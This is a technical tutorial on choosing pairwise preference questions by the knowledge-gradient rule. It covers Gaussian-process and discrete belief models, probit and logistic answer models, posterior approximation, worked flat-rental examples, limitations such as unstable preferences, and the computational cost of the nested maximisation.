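# Choosing pairwise preference questions by their effect on the best expected utility: the knowledge-gradient approach

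## Setting up the problem: an uncertain utility function and a model of answers

Preference elicitation means asking people about their preferences so that a system can choose well on their behalf. The system might be picking a flat for a tenant, a gait for someone who walks in a powered exoskeleton, or the settings of a computer animation. It starts with partial knowledge of what the person wants, and answering questions takes time and patience, so it matters which ones the system asks. One way to choose them is the knowledge-gradient rule, which scores each possible question by how much the answer should raise, on average, the expected utility of the best choice the system could then make.

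The *decision maker* is the person who answers the questions and whose interests the recommendation should serve. An *outcome*, or option, is anything that can appear in a question or be recommended. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the decision maker likes more. The system does not observe this function directly, so it learns about it through *pairwise queries*, in which the decision maker sees two outcomes and says which one they prefer.

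Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, describe the loop of a typical elicitation system. The system starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. It asks a question, records the answer and updates the distribution. It repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is small enough or the decision maker wants to stop, then recommends one outcome.

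To choose that outcome, the system averages each outcome's utility over all the functions it still considers possible, giving more probable functions more weight. This average is the outcome's *posterior expected utility*, and the recommendation is the outcome where it is highest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}[\,u(x) \mid \text{answers so far}\,]$$

The same choice minimises expected regret, the average shortfall in utility from the decision maker's true favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier also consider minimax regret, which uses no probabilities and selects the outcome whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. Minimax regret suits cases where nobody can supply a sensible starting distribution, but it has no natural way to handle mistaken answers. The knowledge-gradient rule needs probabilities in any case, because it averages over the answers the decision maker might give.

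A numerical rating would carry more information than a comparison, which yields at most one bit and leaves out how strong the preference is. But people find ratings hard to give. Sertkaya and Ryzhov (2023), in *Approximate Gaussian Process Regression with Pairwise Comparison Data*, give the example of a test market, where customers may be unable to put a meaningful number on their reaction to one product design but find it easier to say which of two designs they like more. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, say it is well known that people compare better than they rate and cite work going back to 1927, but neither paper tests the claim.

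### Two ways to represent beliefs

The simplest representation is a finite list of candidate utility functions with weights that add up to one. Suppose a system must choose among three flats for a tenant: a central one, a quiet one and a large one. It considers three kinds of tenant possible, one who cares most about the city, one about quiet and one about space. Suppose also that the tenant names the flat they truly prefer nine times in ten, whichever two flats the question shows. The system asks about the central and the quiet flat, and the tenant picks the central one.

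| | Central flat | Quiet flat | Large flat | Weight before | Chance of answering "central" | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City function | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Quiet function | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Space function | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Expected utility before | 4.20 | 5.40 | 6.40 | | | |
| Expected utility after | 7.56 | 1.72 | 6.72 | | | |

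The weights before the question form the *prior*. Under the prior, the large flat has the highest expected utility, 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.40, so the system would recommend it if it had to choose immediately. The large flat ranks first only under the least likely of the three functions, but it is a decent second choice under the other two.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*. The system multiplies each utility function's weight by the probability of the observed answer under that function, which gives 0.27, 0.05 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.50, is the prior probability that the tenant would answer "central". Dividing each product by 0.50 makes the weights add up to one again. The central flat now has the highest expected utility, 7.56, so the recommendation changes. The opposite answer would have put a weight of 0.90 on the quiet function and made the quiet flat the recommendation.

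The expected utility of the large flat also rose, from 6.40 to 6.72, although the question did not mention it. Each candidate function assigns a utility to every outcome, so an answer about two outcomes can change the expected utilities of the others. Viappiani and Boutilier get the same effect with utility functions that add up weighted attributes, such as a car's fuel economy, engine size and colour, where the uncertainty is about the weights. A program can store a large random sample of these weights and use it as the list of candidate functions. However, a function missing from a fixed list can never gain probability, no matter how many answers support it.

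A *Gaussian process* avoids listing functions at all. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A mean function gives the expected utility of each outcome. A covariance function, or kernel, supplies the variance of each utility, which measures how uncertain it is, and the covariance between any two utilities, which measures how far news about one carries over to the other. A common kernel for outcomes described by a single number is

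$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance and $\ell$, the lengthscale, sets how quickly the link between two outcomes fades as they move apart.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the example of a woman's preferred home temperature between 10 and 25 degrees. It uses a lengthscale of 1.5 degrees, so the prior correlation between the utilities of 20 and 21 degrees is about 0.80, and between those of 20 and 25 degrees it is below 0.01. After 19 error-free comparisons, it was still unclear from the model whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the model's probability that she did was close to one, even though no question had compared those two temperatures directly.

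The approach goes back to *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005), which put a Gaussian process prior on the hidden function and learned it from pairwise preferences. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard modelling choice in preferential Bayesian optimization, which uses comparisons to search for a person's best option. One practical advantage is that the posterior mean function gives each option's posterior expected utility, so the recommended option is the one with the highest posterior mean.

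### Two models of the answers

To apply Bayes' rule, we need the probability of each answer under each possible utility function. The flat example used a constant error rate, which makes a mistake as likely on an easy question as on a hard one. The two models in common use are more realistic because they make mistakes less likely as the gap between the two utilities grows.

Chu and Ghahramani derive the *probit* model by supposing that the decision maker perceives each utility with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then picks whichever outcome seems better. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

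$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When the utilities are equal, the formula gives one half. As $\sigma$ approaches zero the answers become error-free, and as it grows without limit they become coin tosses.

Notation varies between papers, which can cause mistakes when copying parameter values. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses $\lambda$ for the same noise parameter. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) omits the $\sqrt{2}$, so its $\sigma$ must be about 1.41 times as large to describe the same person.

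The *logistic* model, which Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, use in their experiments, is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(u(x)-u(y))/\lambda\big)}$$

The logistic model also follows from perception errors if they have a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. When the utilities differ by the noise level $\lambda$, the decision maker picks the worse outcome about 27% of the time, and when they differ by $5\lambda$, less than 1% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier write the model with $\gamma = 1/\lambda$, so a higher $\gamma$ means more reliable answers.

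After suitable rescaling, the two curves are nearly identical when the options have similar utilities. As the gap in utility grows, the probability of choosing the worse option falls much faster under the probit model. A careless answer to an easy question therefore distorts beliefs more under that model.

In their usual form, both models also assume that the errors in different answers are independent, which is not always true. Benavoli gives the example of draughts in a house that change how each temperature feels, in the same way every time that temperature is compared. In a simulation with 80 such comparisons, the ordinary probit model fitted the disturbance as if it were real preference and understated the uncertainty. A version that used one error for each temperature, shared across all its comparisons, did better.

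### What comparisons cannot reveal

Both formulas depend on utilities only through the difference $u(x)-u(y)$. Adding 100 to every utility changes no difference and no answer probability, so comparisons can never determine the zero point. The zero point doesn't affect the recommendation, because a shift changes all expected utilities equally. For the same reason, a prior mean of zero everywhere is harmless.

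Doubling every utility and the noise parameter leaves $(u(x)-u(y))/\sigma$ unchanged, so we cannot tell from any set of answers whether a person has strong preferences and noisy perception or mild preferences and sharp perception. Practitioners therefore fix either the utility scale or the noise parameter and learn the other. Benavoli and colleagues set $\sigma^2 = 1/2$, which makes $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ equal to one, and let the kernel variance account for the scale of the utilities. Wu and Gardner set their $\sigma$ to one. An expected utility gain of 0.3 is then measured in units of the decision maker's own noise, so comparing such gains across people requires further assumptions.

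Error-free answers provide even less information because, as Benavoli explains, any increasing transformation of the utility function predicts exactly the same answers. Comparisons therefore reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the size of the gaps between them. The constant-error model has the same defect, which can affect the recommendation. Squaring every utility in the table preserves the order of the flats under each function and the chance of every possible answer. But the prior expected utilities become 37.2 for the central flat, 50.8 for the quiet one and 41.6 for the large one, so the recommendation before any question changes from the large flat to the quiet one.

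Choosing by expected utility requires information about the size of the utility gaps between outcomes, because it weighs a large gain under one utility function against a small loss under another. In the probit and logistic models, some of this information comes from how often the decision maker's answers conflict, because frequent reversals suggest that two outcomes are close in utility. The rest comes from the prior. A practitioner who expects reliable answers and can ask only a few questions therefore relies on the prior for the strength of preferences, even if no one chose it for that purpose.

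### Approximating the posterior

If the decision maker could report utilities with normally distributed errors, a Gaussian process prior would lead to a Gaussian process posterior, with exact formulas for its mean and covariance. A comparison gives one of two answers instead of a normally distributed number, so the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process and those formulas don't apply.

A single answer is enough to make the posterior non-Gaussian. Let $d = u(x)-u(y)$ have a standard normal prior, set $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, and suppose the decision maker prefers $x$. The posterior density of $d$ is then proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}\,\Phi(d)$. The factor $\Phi(d)$ shrinks the left side of the bell curve and leaves the far right almost unchanged, so the posterior is asymmetric, with its peak at about 0.51 and its mean at about 0.56. An error-free answer would cut the curve off at zero. More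 generally, Benavoli and colleagues proved that the exact posterior under the probit model is a skew Gaussian process, which extends the Gaussian process to allow this kind of asymmetry.

Most implementations replace it with an ordinary Gaussian process. The *Laplace approximation*, which Chu and Ghahramani adopted, begins by finding the most probable utilities at the outcomes in the questions so far. For $m$ answers, these are the values $\mathbf{f}$ that minimise

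$$S(\mathbf{f}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}$$

where $z_k$ is the utility of the preferred outcome in question $k$ minus that of the other, divided by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance matrix. The sum penalises utilities that contradict the answers, and the last term penalises utilities that are implausible under the prior. The problem is convex, so a standard optimiser will not get stuck at a false minimum. The method then measures the curvature of $S$ at the minimum and puts a normal distribution there, narrow where the curvature is high and wide where it is low. In the one-question example it gives a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.81, against true values of 0.56 and 0.83.

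*Variational* approximation uses the normal distribution that differs least from the exact posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes into account the posterior's overall shape, not just its peak. A third option is to match moments by using the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the exact posterior. Sertkaya and Ryzhov do this after every error-free answer and treat each approximation as the prior for the next question.

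Researchers disagree about how much harm the approximation does. Benavoli and colleagues compared the exact posterior with Laplace's approximation on six standard test functions with up to six inputs, repeating each 100-comparison run 20 times. Using the exact posterior led to better options on all six functions under every question-choosing rule they tried, and it took less computing time. They did not test the knowledge gradient. *Expectation propagation*, a more elaborate form of moment matching, does not always solve the problem. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports an example with 45 comparisons in which strong skewness made both expectation propagation and Laplace's approximation inaccurate.

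Gaussian approximations remain popular because they reduce beliefs to means and covariances, which let a program compute scores quickly. Lin and colleagues use one, Laplace's method, in their experiments. A poor fit can still lead to a good recommendation. Sertkaya and Ryzhov found that their approximation estimated the function's height badly but could still locate its best points. Errors are more worrying when they move the peak of the posterior mean. In a one-dimensional example with seven comparisons, Benavoli and colleagues found that Laplace's method heavily underestimated the utility at 0.19, close to the true optimum at zero.

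## Scoring a question by the decision it could change

Before asking a question, the system can work out how each possible answer could change its recommendation. In the flat example, the system would now recommend the large flat, which has an expected utility of 6.40. If it first asked the tenant to choose between the central and the quiet flat, it would recommend whichever one the tenant picked. The expected utility of that flat would then be 7.56 if the tenant picked the central one and 9.08 if they picked the quiet one. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.5 × 7.56 + 0.5 × 9.08 = 8.32. Asking the question therefore adds 8.32 − 6.40 = 1.92 to the expected utility of the recommendation.

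The knowledge-gradient rule computes this gain, the *decision value* $V$, for every candidate question and asks the one with the highest. Let $D$ stand for the answers so far, $q$ for a candidate question and $r$ for the answer to it. The average value of the best choice after the answer is

$$W(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q, D)\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[\,u(x) \mid D, q, r\,]$$

and the decision value is

$$V(q) = W(q) - \max_x \mathbb{E}[\,u(x) \mid D\,]$$

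The probability of each answer, $P(r \mid q, D)$, is the answer model's probability averaged over all the utility functions still possible given $D$.

The subtracted term is the value of the best choice now, which doesn't depend on $q$. In the flat example it is 6.40 for all three possible questions:

| Question | W | V |
|---|---|---|
| Central or quiet flat? | 8.32 | 1.92 |
| Quiet or large flat? | 8.32 | 1.92 |
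| Central or large flat? | 7.68 | 1.28 |

Subtracting the same number from every score does not change their order, so a program that only has to pick a question can maximise $W$ and skip the subtraction. $V$ is useful when the size of the gain matters, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using $V$ to decide when to stop asking.

The top two questions in the table tie because both separate the quiet function from the other two and, with a constant error rate, produce the same answer probabilities. A question's score depends on what its answer would reveal, regardless of which flats it compares.

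The names and symbols for these quantities vary between papers. Lin and colleagues use $V$ for the difference, but Astudillo and colleagues write $V_n$ for $W$. Astudillo and colleagues also describe the rule as asking the question that would be best if it were the last. Viappiani and Boutilier call $W$ the expected posterior utility and $V$ the expected value of information. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, call $W$ the posterior expected utility, which is easy to confuse with the posterior expected utility of a single outcome.

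### Why a free question never has negative value

Let $x^*$ be the present recommendation. The system could always ask the question, ignore the answer and recommend $x^*$ anyway. On average, this would be worth exactly what $x^*$ is worth now:

$$\sum_r P(r \mid q, D)\; \mathbb{E}[\,u(x^*) \mid D, q, r\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,u(x^*) \mid D\,]$$

The large flat illustrates this. Its expected utility rises to 6.72 after one answer and falls to 6.08 after the other, and the average of the two is 6.40. Putting the left side of this equation in place of the present best value in the definition of $V$ gives

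$$V(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q, D)\,\Big(\max_x \mathbb{E}[\,u(x) \mid D, q, r\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,u(x^*) \mid D, q, r\,]\Big)$$

Each bracket is the gain from being able to change the recommendation after that answer. The maximum runs over all outcomes, including $x^*$, so neither the brackets nor $V$ can be negative.

In this formula, the bracket for an answer is zero if $x^*$ is still optimal after that answer. A question is therefore worthless ($V = 0$) if $x^*$ would still be optimal after every possible answer. If some possible answer would make another outcome strictly better, $V$ is positive.

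This is a special case of a general result about information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) states it as a lemma for any decision maker who observes an uncertain quantity perfectly before acting. The result holds on average, but an individual answer can still mislead the system into a worse recommendation.

It also applies only when answering a question takes no time or effort. In pilot studies that Lin and colleagues ran at Meta, data scientists and engineers took about 8 to 13 seconds on average to compare two outcomes. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) assigns each question a penalty, which can reflect mental effort as well as time, and counts a question as worthwhile only if its decision value exceeds that penalty.

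The proof also relies on exact updating by Bayes' rule. If a program approximates the posterior after each answer, the updated expected utilities of $x^*$ may no longer average to its current expected utility. The computed $V$ can then be slightly negative, or slightly positive for a question that could not change the decision.

### Information that leaves the recommendation unchanged

The score can be higher for a less informative question than for a more informative one. Suppose a decision maker has four options, A, B, C and D, and answers questions about them without error. With probability 0.7, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. With probability 0.3, A is worth 4 and B is worth 9. One of C and D is worth 1 and the other 2, with each order equally likely and independent of the values of A and B.

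A has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and B has 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. C and D have an expected utility of 1.5 each. The system would therefore recommend A now.

If the system first asks about A and B, the answer is "A" with probability 0.7. A is then certain to be worth 10, and the system recommends it. The answer is "B" with probability 0.3, and the system then recommends B, which is worth 9. So $W$ = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 and $V$ = 9.7 − 8.2 = 1.5. All of this gain comes from the answer "B", which leads the system to recommend an option worth 9 instead of one worth 4: 0.3 × (9 − 4) = 1.5. No further question could add anything, because the system already recommends the decision maker's favourite after either answer.

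If it asks about C and D instead, it learns which of them is worth 2. A still has an expected utility of 8.2 after either answer, so the recommendation stays the same and $V$ is zero.

The information in an error-free answer is its entropy, $-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$, in bits. A question with two equally likely answers provides one bit, the most that any two-answer question can provide. If the answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the question provides 0.88 bits.

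| Question | Chance of each answer | Best choice afterwards | W | V | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.7 and 0.3 | A, worth 10, or B, worth 9 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.88 bits |
| C or D? | 0.5 and 0.5 | A, worth 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A or B against C or D (four questions) | 1 and 0 | A, worth 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 bits |

A system that chose the most informative question would ask about C and D, then recommend A, as it would have without asking.

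An answer can also be useful when it lowers the expected utility of the best choice. If B were worth 7 instead of 9 in the less likely case, the answer "B" would lower that expected utility from 8.2 to 7. The question would still have a decision value of 0.3 × (7 − 4) = 0.9, because without it the system would have recommended A, which is worth only 4 in that case.

Information and decision value can also agree. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a choice among four laptops for a buyer who is equally likely to care only about processor speed or only about battery life. The best expected utility before any question is 0.55. Each of the six comparisons reveals which feature the buyer cares about, which provides one bit of information and raises the best expected utility to 1. The two measures agree here because the system is uncertain only about this preference, which determines the right recommendation.

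In most problems, an answer shifts beliefs without settling them, and the question is useful only if the shift could be large enough to change the best choice. Another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has five items with two features each. A single unknown weight, equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, sets how much the buyer cares about the first feature relative to the second. Expected utilities depend only on the average of this weight, which starts at 0.5. One item is the best choice as long as the average stays between about 0.47 and 0.67. With error-free answers, each of the ten comparisons could push the average out of this range, and their decision values run from 0.072 to 0.124. When the answers are very unreliable, the decision value of five of the ten comparisons rounds to 0.000, because their answers still move the average but hardly ever far enough to change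 the best choice.

Chajewska and colleagues proved a related result for medical decisions. Their system asks a patient to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the answer shows whether the patient's utility for the certain outcome is above or below $p$. When the system's beliefs about the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable $p$ is always one at which two treatment strategies tie for best, so the system only has to consider those values instead of infinitely many.

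### What the score assumes

The maximum in $W$ runs over a fixed set of outcomes that the system could recommend. If A and B became unavailable in the four-option example, asking about them would have a decision value of zero. Asking about C and D would then have a decision value of 0.5, because the system could recommend an option worth 2 instead of one worth 1.5 on average. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a question is useless to a practitioner who expects to reuse the answers for other decisions with other options.

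The final choice is also risk-neutral with respect to utility. It depends only on an option's average utility across the functions the system considers possible, not on how much that utility varies. A is worth 10 or 4 and B is worth 6 or 9, so a designer who wanted to guard against the worst case would recommend B. Minimax regret also selects B, because its largest possible shortfall is 4, against 5 for A. The system's risk neutrality is separate from the decision maker's own attitude to risk. For example, a utility function can express a dislike of financial gambles while the system remains risk-neutral about its uncertainty over which function is right.

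Not everyone accepts that a rational choice has to depend on the average alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. But giving up expected utility can mean giving up the guarantee that free questions never hurt. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) considers people who violate independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Such a person might prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, yet prefer to commit to lottery 1 when a die roll will decide whether they get the lottery they chose or some fixed third one. If they could see the die before choosing, they would pick lottery 2 whenever the choice mattered, and so end up with the overall gamble they like less. They would therefore rather not see the die, even for free.

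Averaging across utility functions also requires a common scale. If we double the utilities in the less likely case, so that A is worth 8 and B is worth 18, a person with those utilities would still make the same choices, even between gambles. But the expected utility of A becomes 9.4 and that of B becomes 9.6, so the system now recommends B, and the decision value of asking about A and B rises from 1.5 to 2.8. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on a distribution over utility functions are sensitive in this way to how each function is represented. In the 2002 paper, Boutilier suggests that readers troubled by this can treat utility as expected monetary value. That gives the functions the same unit, but it only works where money is a reasonable measure of what the person cares about.

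The score is calculated as if the next question were the last, so it leaves out any value an answer would have only in combination with later answers. If no single answer could change the recommendation, every question scores zero, even when two answers together would change it. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that planning a whole sequence of questions is generally more effective, but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

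### When people form their preferences while answering

The score also assumes that preferences are stable, which Wakker states as the condition that receiving information must not change what the person wants. If it does, the old recommendation's expected utility after the answer need not average out to its present value, and asking a question can do harm. Suppose that comparing A and B closely lowers the decision maker's utility for each by 2. The best choice after the answer is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7 on average, less than A's expected utility of 8.2 before the question.

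Viappiani and Boutilier raise this objection themselves. They cite behavioural economics research suggesting that people often construct some of their preferences while deciding, so there may be no complete utility function for the system to uncover. Medical research gives this worry some support. Chajewska and colleagues report that different elicitation methods produce very different utilities for the same person, and that the final values depend on the order in which the interviewer varies the probabilities in a gamble. Those interviews asked people to weigh risks, which is harder than comparing two options, so the effect may be smaller for pairwise queries.

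Viappiani and Boutilier reply that the fixed utility function is a methodological convenience. They think recommender systems should help people discover and construct their preferences, and that better methods would take this into account. But they argue that a system still has to find out what those preferences are, whether they existed beforehand or formed during the questioning.

This reply is convincing once preferences have settled. If a tenant realises during the first few questions that quiet matters most, later answers are ordinary evidence about that preference, and $V$ scores the remaining questions sensibly. The reply is less convincing for the early questions, because $V$ treats each one as a measurement and ignores any effect it has on what the tenant comes to want. The answer models don't fix this, because they allow for random mistakes but not for a series of questions that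 steers someone in one direction.

It can also be hard to tell whether such an influence is harmful, because the answers alone don't show why the decision maker's preferences changed. If the decision maker likes A and B less because a close look revealed real drawbacks, the earlier figure of 8.2 was too high, and the question corrected it. If they like them less because of how the system presented the options, the question made them worse off.

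Repeating a few questions later in the session provides a partial check. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, as in the flat example, two answers to the same question should disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A much higher rate of disagreement would suggest that preferences are shifting or that the model's error rate is too low. A low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, since people may stick to a preference that the first question led them to form.

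## Computing the score: the knowledge-gradient family and its nested maximisation

The idea of valuing an observation by how much it improves a decision comes from statistical decision theory. In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the expected value of sample information as the expected utility of the best action after seeing a sample, minus that of the best action without it. The decision value $V$ is the same quantity with an answer in place of the sample. Mockus used this value in 1972 to decide what to observe next when searching for the maximum of an unknown function, and Gupta and Miescke used it in 1996 to decide which of several populations to sample next when trying to pick the best one.

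Frazier, Powell and Dayanik named the rule the knowledge gradient in 2008. The name refers to the rise in expected value from one more measurement, not to the slope of the utility function. Their first paper treated alternatives with unrelated values. A second, in 2009, allowed correlations, so that measuring one alternative also changes beliefs about the others. Wu and Gardner list later extensions to continuous spaces, to several measurements at once and to measurements that include derivatives. The goal can also be to rank a whole set of items, such as essays that teachers mark by comparing two at a time, instead of choosing the single best one. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) propose three knowledge-gradient scores for this in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*.

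Researchers in preference elicitation used the same rule before it was called the knowledge gradient. Chajewska, Koller and Parr used it in 2000 to choose questions for patients. In 2022, Lin and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying the knowledge gradient to pairwise queries under a Gaussian process, though with a simplified score, EUBO.

### When the answer is a number

The 2009 version is easiest to follow with ratings. Suppose a tenant rates flats on a numerical scale, with normally distributed error, and the system's beliefs about the flats' utilities are jointly normal. The large flat has an expected utility of 5, the quiet flat 4.5 and the central flat 4. The system could recommend the large flat now, or first ask for a rating of the quiet one.

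Let $\mu(x)$ be the present expected utility of outcome $x$, and $k(x,m)$ the covariance between its utility and that of the outcome $m$ that the tenant rates. If the error in a rating has variance $\tau^2$, the expected utility of $x$ after the rating is

$$\mu'(x) = \mu(x) + b(x)\,Z, \qquad b(x) = \frac{k(x,m)}{\sqrt{k(m,m)+\tau^2}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rating exceeds its expected value. Before the tenant answers, $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. The same $Z$ appears in the formula for every outcome, so each outcome's new expected utility moves along a straight line as $Z$ varies. The line's height at $Z = 0$ is the present expected utility, and its slope shows how much the rating reveals about that outcome. The system will recommend the outcome whose line is highest at the value of $Z$ that occurs. The knowledge gradient is therefore

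$$\mathrm{KG}(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_x \big(\mu(x) + b(x)\,Z\big)\Big] - \max_x \mu(x)$$

Suppose the quiet flat's utility and the rating error each have variance 2, so the rating has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. The large flat's utility is unrelated to the quiet flat's, but the central flat's utility has a covariance of −2 with the quiet flat's, because people who love quiet tend to dislike the city centre. The slopes are 1 for the quiet flat, 0 for the large one and −1 for the central one.

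| Rating of the quiet flat | Chance | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 16% | Central flat |
| Between 2.5 and 5.5 | 53% | Large flat |
| Above 5.5 | 31% | Quiet flat |

The expected maximum of several lines has an exact formula. A program sorts the lines by slope and drops any line that is never the highest. If $L$ lines remain, with slopes $b_1 < \dots < b_L$, and lines $i$ and $i+1$ cross at $Z = c_i$, then

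$$\mathrm{KG}(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} (b_{i+1}-b_i)\, f(-|c_i|), \qquad f(z) = \phi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. In the example, the crossings are at −1 and 0.5, so the score is $f(-1) + f(-0.5) = 0.083 + 0.198 = 0.281$. The sorting takes roughly $M \log M$ steps for $M$ alternatives. A program has to repeat it for each of the $M$ alternatives that it could ask about, so choosing the best measurement costs $O(M^2 \log M)$. For 100 alternatives, that is about 66,000 steps.

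The 0.083 comes from the chance of switching to the central flat, which the tenant didn't rate. Expected improvement, probably the most common rule in Bayesian optimisation, would not count this gain. Frazier explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) that the derivation of expected improvement assumes the final choice must be something already measured, and that the knowledge gradient drops this assumption.

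### Counting the work for comparisons

A pairwise query has only two possible answers, so the average over answers is a sum of two terms and needs no normal variable. There are many more questions to score, however, because every pair of outcomes is a possible question. Choosing the best one means solving

$$\max_{\{x,y\}} \; \sum_{r} P(r \mid x,y)\; \max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}[\,u(z) \mid x,y,r\,]$$

The rule requires a nested maximisation. The outer maximisation runs over pairs to ask about, and the inner one runs over outcomes to recommend. The inner one has a different solution for every pair and every answer, so the rule takes a lot of computation.

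With 100 outcomes there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Each pair has two possible answers, and for each answer the program must check 100 expected utilities to find the highest. Choosing a single question therefore takes 4,950 × 2 × 100 = 990,000 evaluations.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Hypothetical answers | Expected utilities to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 7,600 |
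| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 | 999,000,000 |

The total computation grows with the cube of the number of outcomes. Scoring a single comparison takes less computation than scoring a single rating, since there are no lines to sort. Almost all the extra computation comes from the number of pairs.

The computing time depends on how the program updates its beliefs. If it has a formula for the expected utilities after each answer, a computer can do 990,000 evaluations in well under a second. If it has to fit a new posterior for every hypothetical answer, 100 outcomes require 9,900 fits. At one second per fit, the tenant would wait two and three-quarter hours for the next question.

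Jayasinghe and colleagues faced this problem because they represent beliefs by random sampling. With 20 items, scoring every pair would have taken 380 sampling runs. Instead, they fit a normal distribution to the current beliefs and use approximate formulas for each hypothetical update. For example, if the expected difference between two items is $m$ and its variance is $v$, they approximate the chance of each answer under the logistic model by putting $m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ into the logistic function in place of $m$. With $m = 1$ and $v = 4$, this gives 0.65, compared with 0.73 if the difference were known to be 1.

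The score is harder to maximise when outcomes are described by continuous variables. An exoskeleton might have six settings, each of which can take any value in a range. Listing ten values of each would give a million outcomes and about 500 billion pairs. A numerical optimiser avoids the list by starting from one question and changing it step by step to raise the score. But each score requires two inner searches, one for the highest posterior mean after each possible answer, so trying 1,000 questions takes 2,000 searches through a six-dimensional space. The posterior mean can have several peaks, and an inner search may stop at the wrong one. If it finds the highest peak for one question but misses it for a nearly identical question, the score appears to jump, which can send the search over questions in the wrong direction.

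### Grids and simulation

The oldest remedy replaces the continuous space in the inner maximisation with a finite list of points. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Pearce and Branke, 2022) reviews this and the other methods for numerical measurements. If the list includes the present recommendation, the computed score is never negative and never exceeds the true score, because the list can only omit possible recommendations. In the rating example, leaving the central flat off the list would lower the score from 0.281 to 0.198.

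That loss varies between questions. A question might be valuable mainly because it could lead to an outcome that lies between the points, so a coarse list can change the order of the questions as well as their scores. A fine list becomes impractical with many inputs, because the number of points needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two of the algorithms in the review used 3,000 random points, many of which can fall in regions where the recommendation would never be. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes spreading the points more evenly with a scrambled Sobol' sequence, but this doesn't remove the exponential growth.

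Monte Carlo methods keep the continuous space and simulate the answers. A program draws a possible rating, updates the expected utilities, finds the new maximum and records how much it has risen. The average rise over many draws estimates the score, and the estimate is unbiased if each inner search finds the true maximum.

The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. In the rating example, three draws give a standard error of 0.26, almost as large as the score itself. About 15% of the time, all three simulated ratings would leave the large flat in first place, making the estimate zero. A thousand draws reduce the standard error to 0.014, but in a continuous space each draw needs its own search.

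Gradients make better use of each draw, because they indicate how to change the question to raise its score. Changing the question also changes the best later recommendation, but a program can hold that recommendation fixed while it differentiates with respect to the question. The envelope theorem justifies this, since a small shift away from the maximum of a smooth function hardly changes its value. As *BoTorch* (2019) notes, this approach yields an unbiased gradient from simulated observations, which a stochastic gradient method can follow in small, noisy steps. The program still has to solve an inner maximisation to get each gradient.

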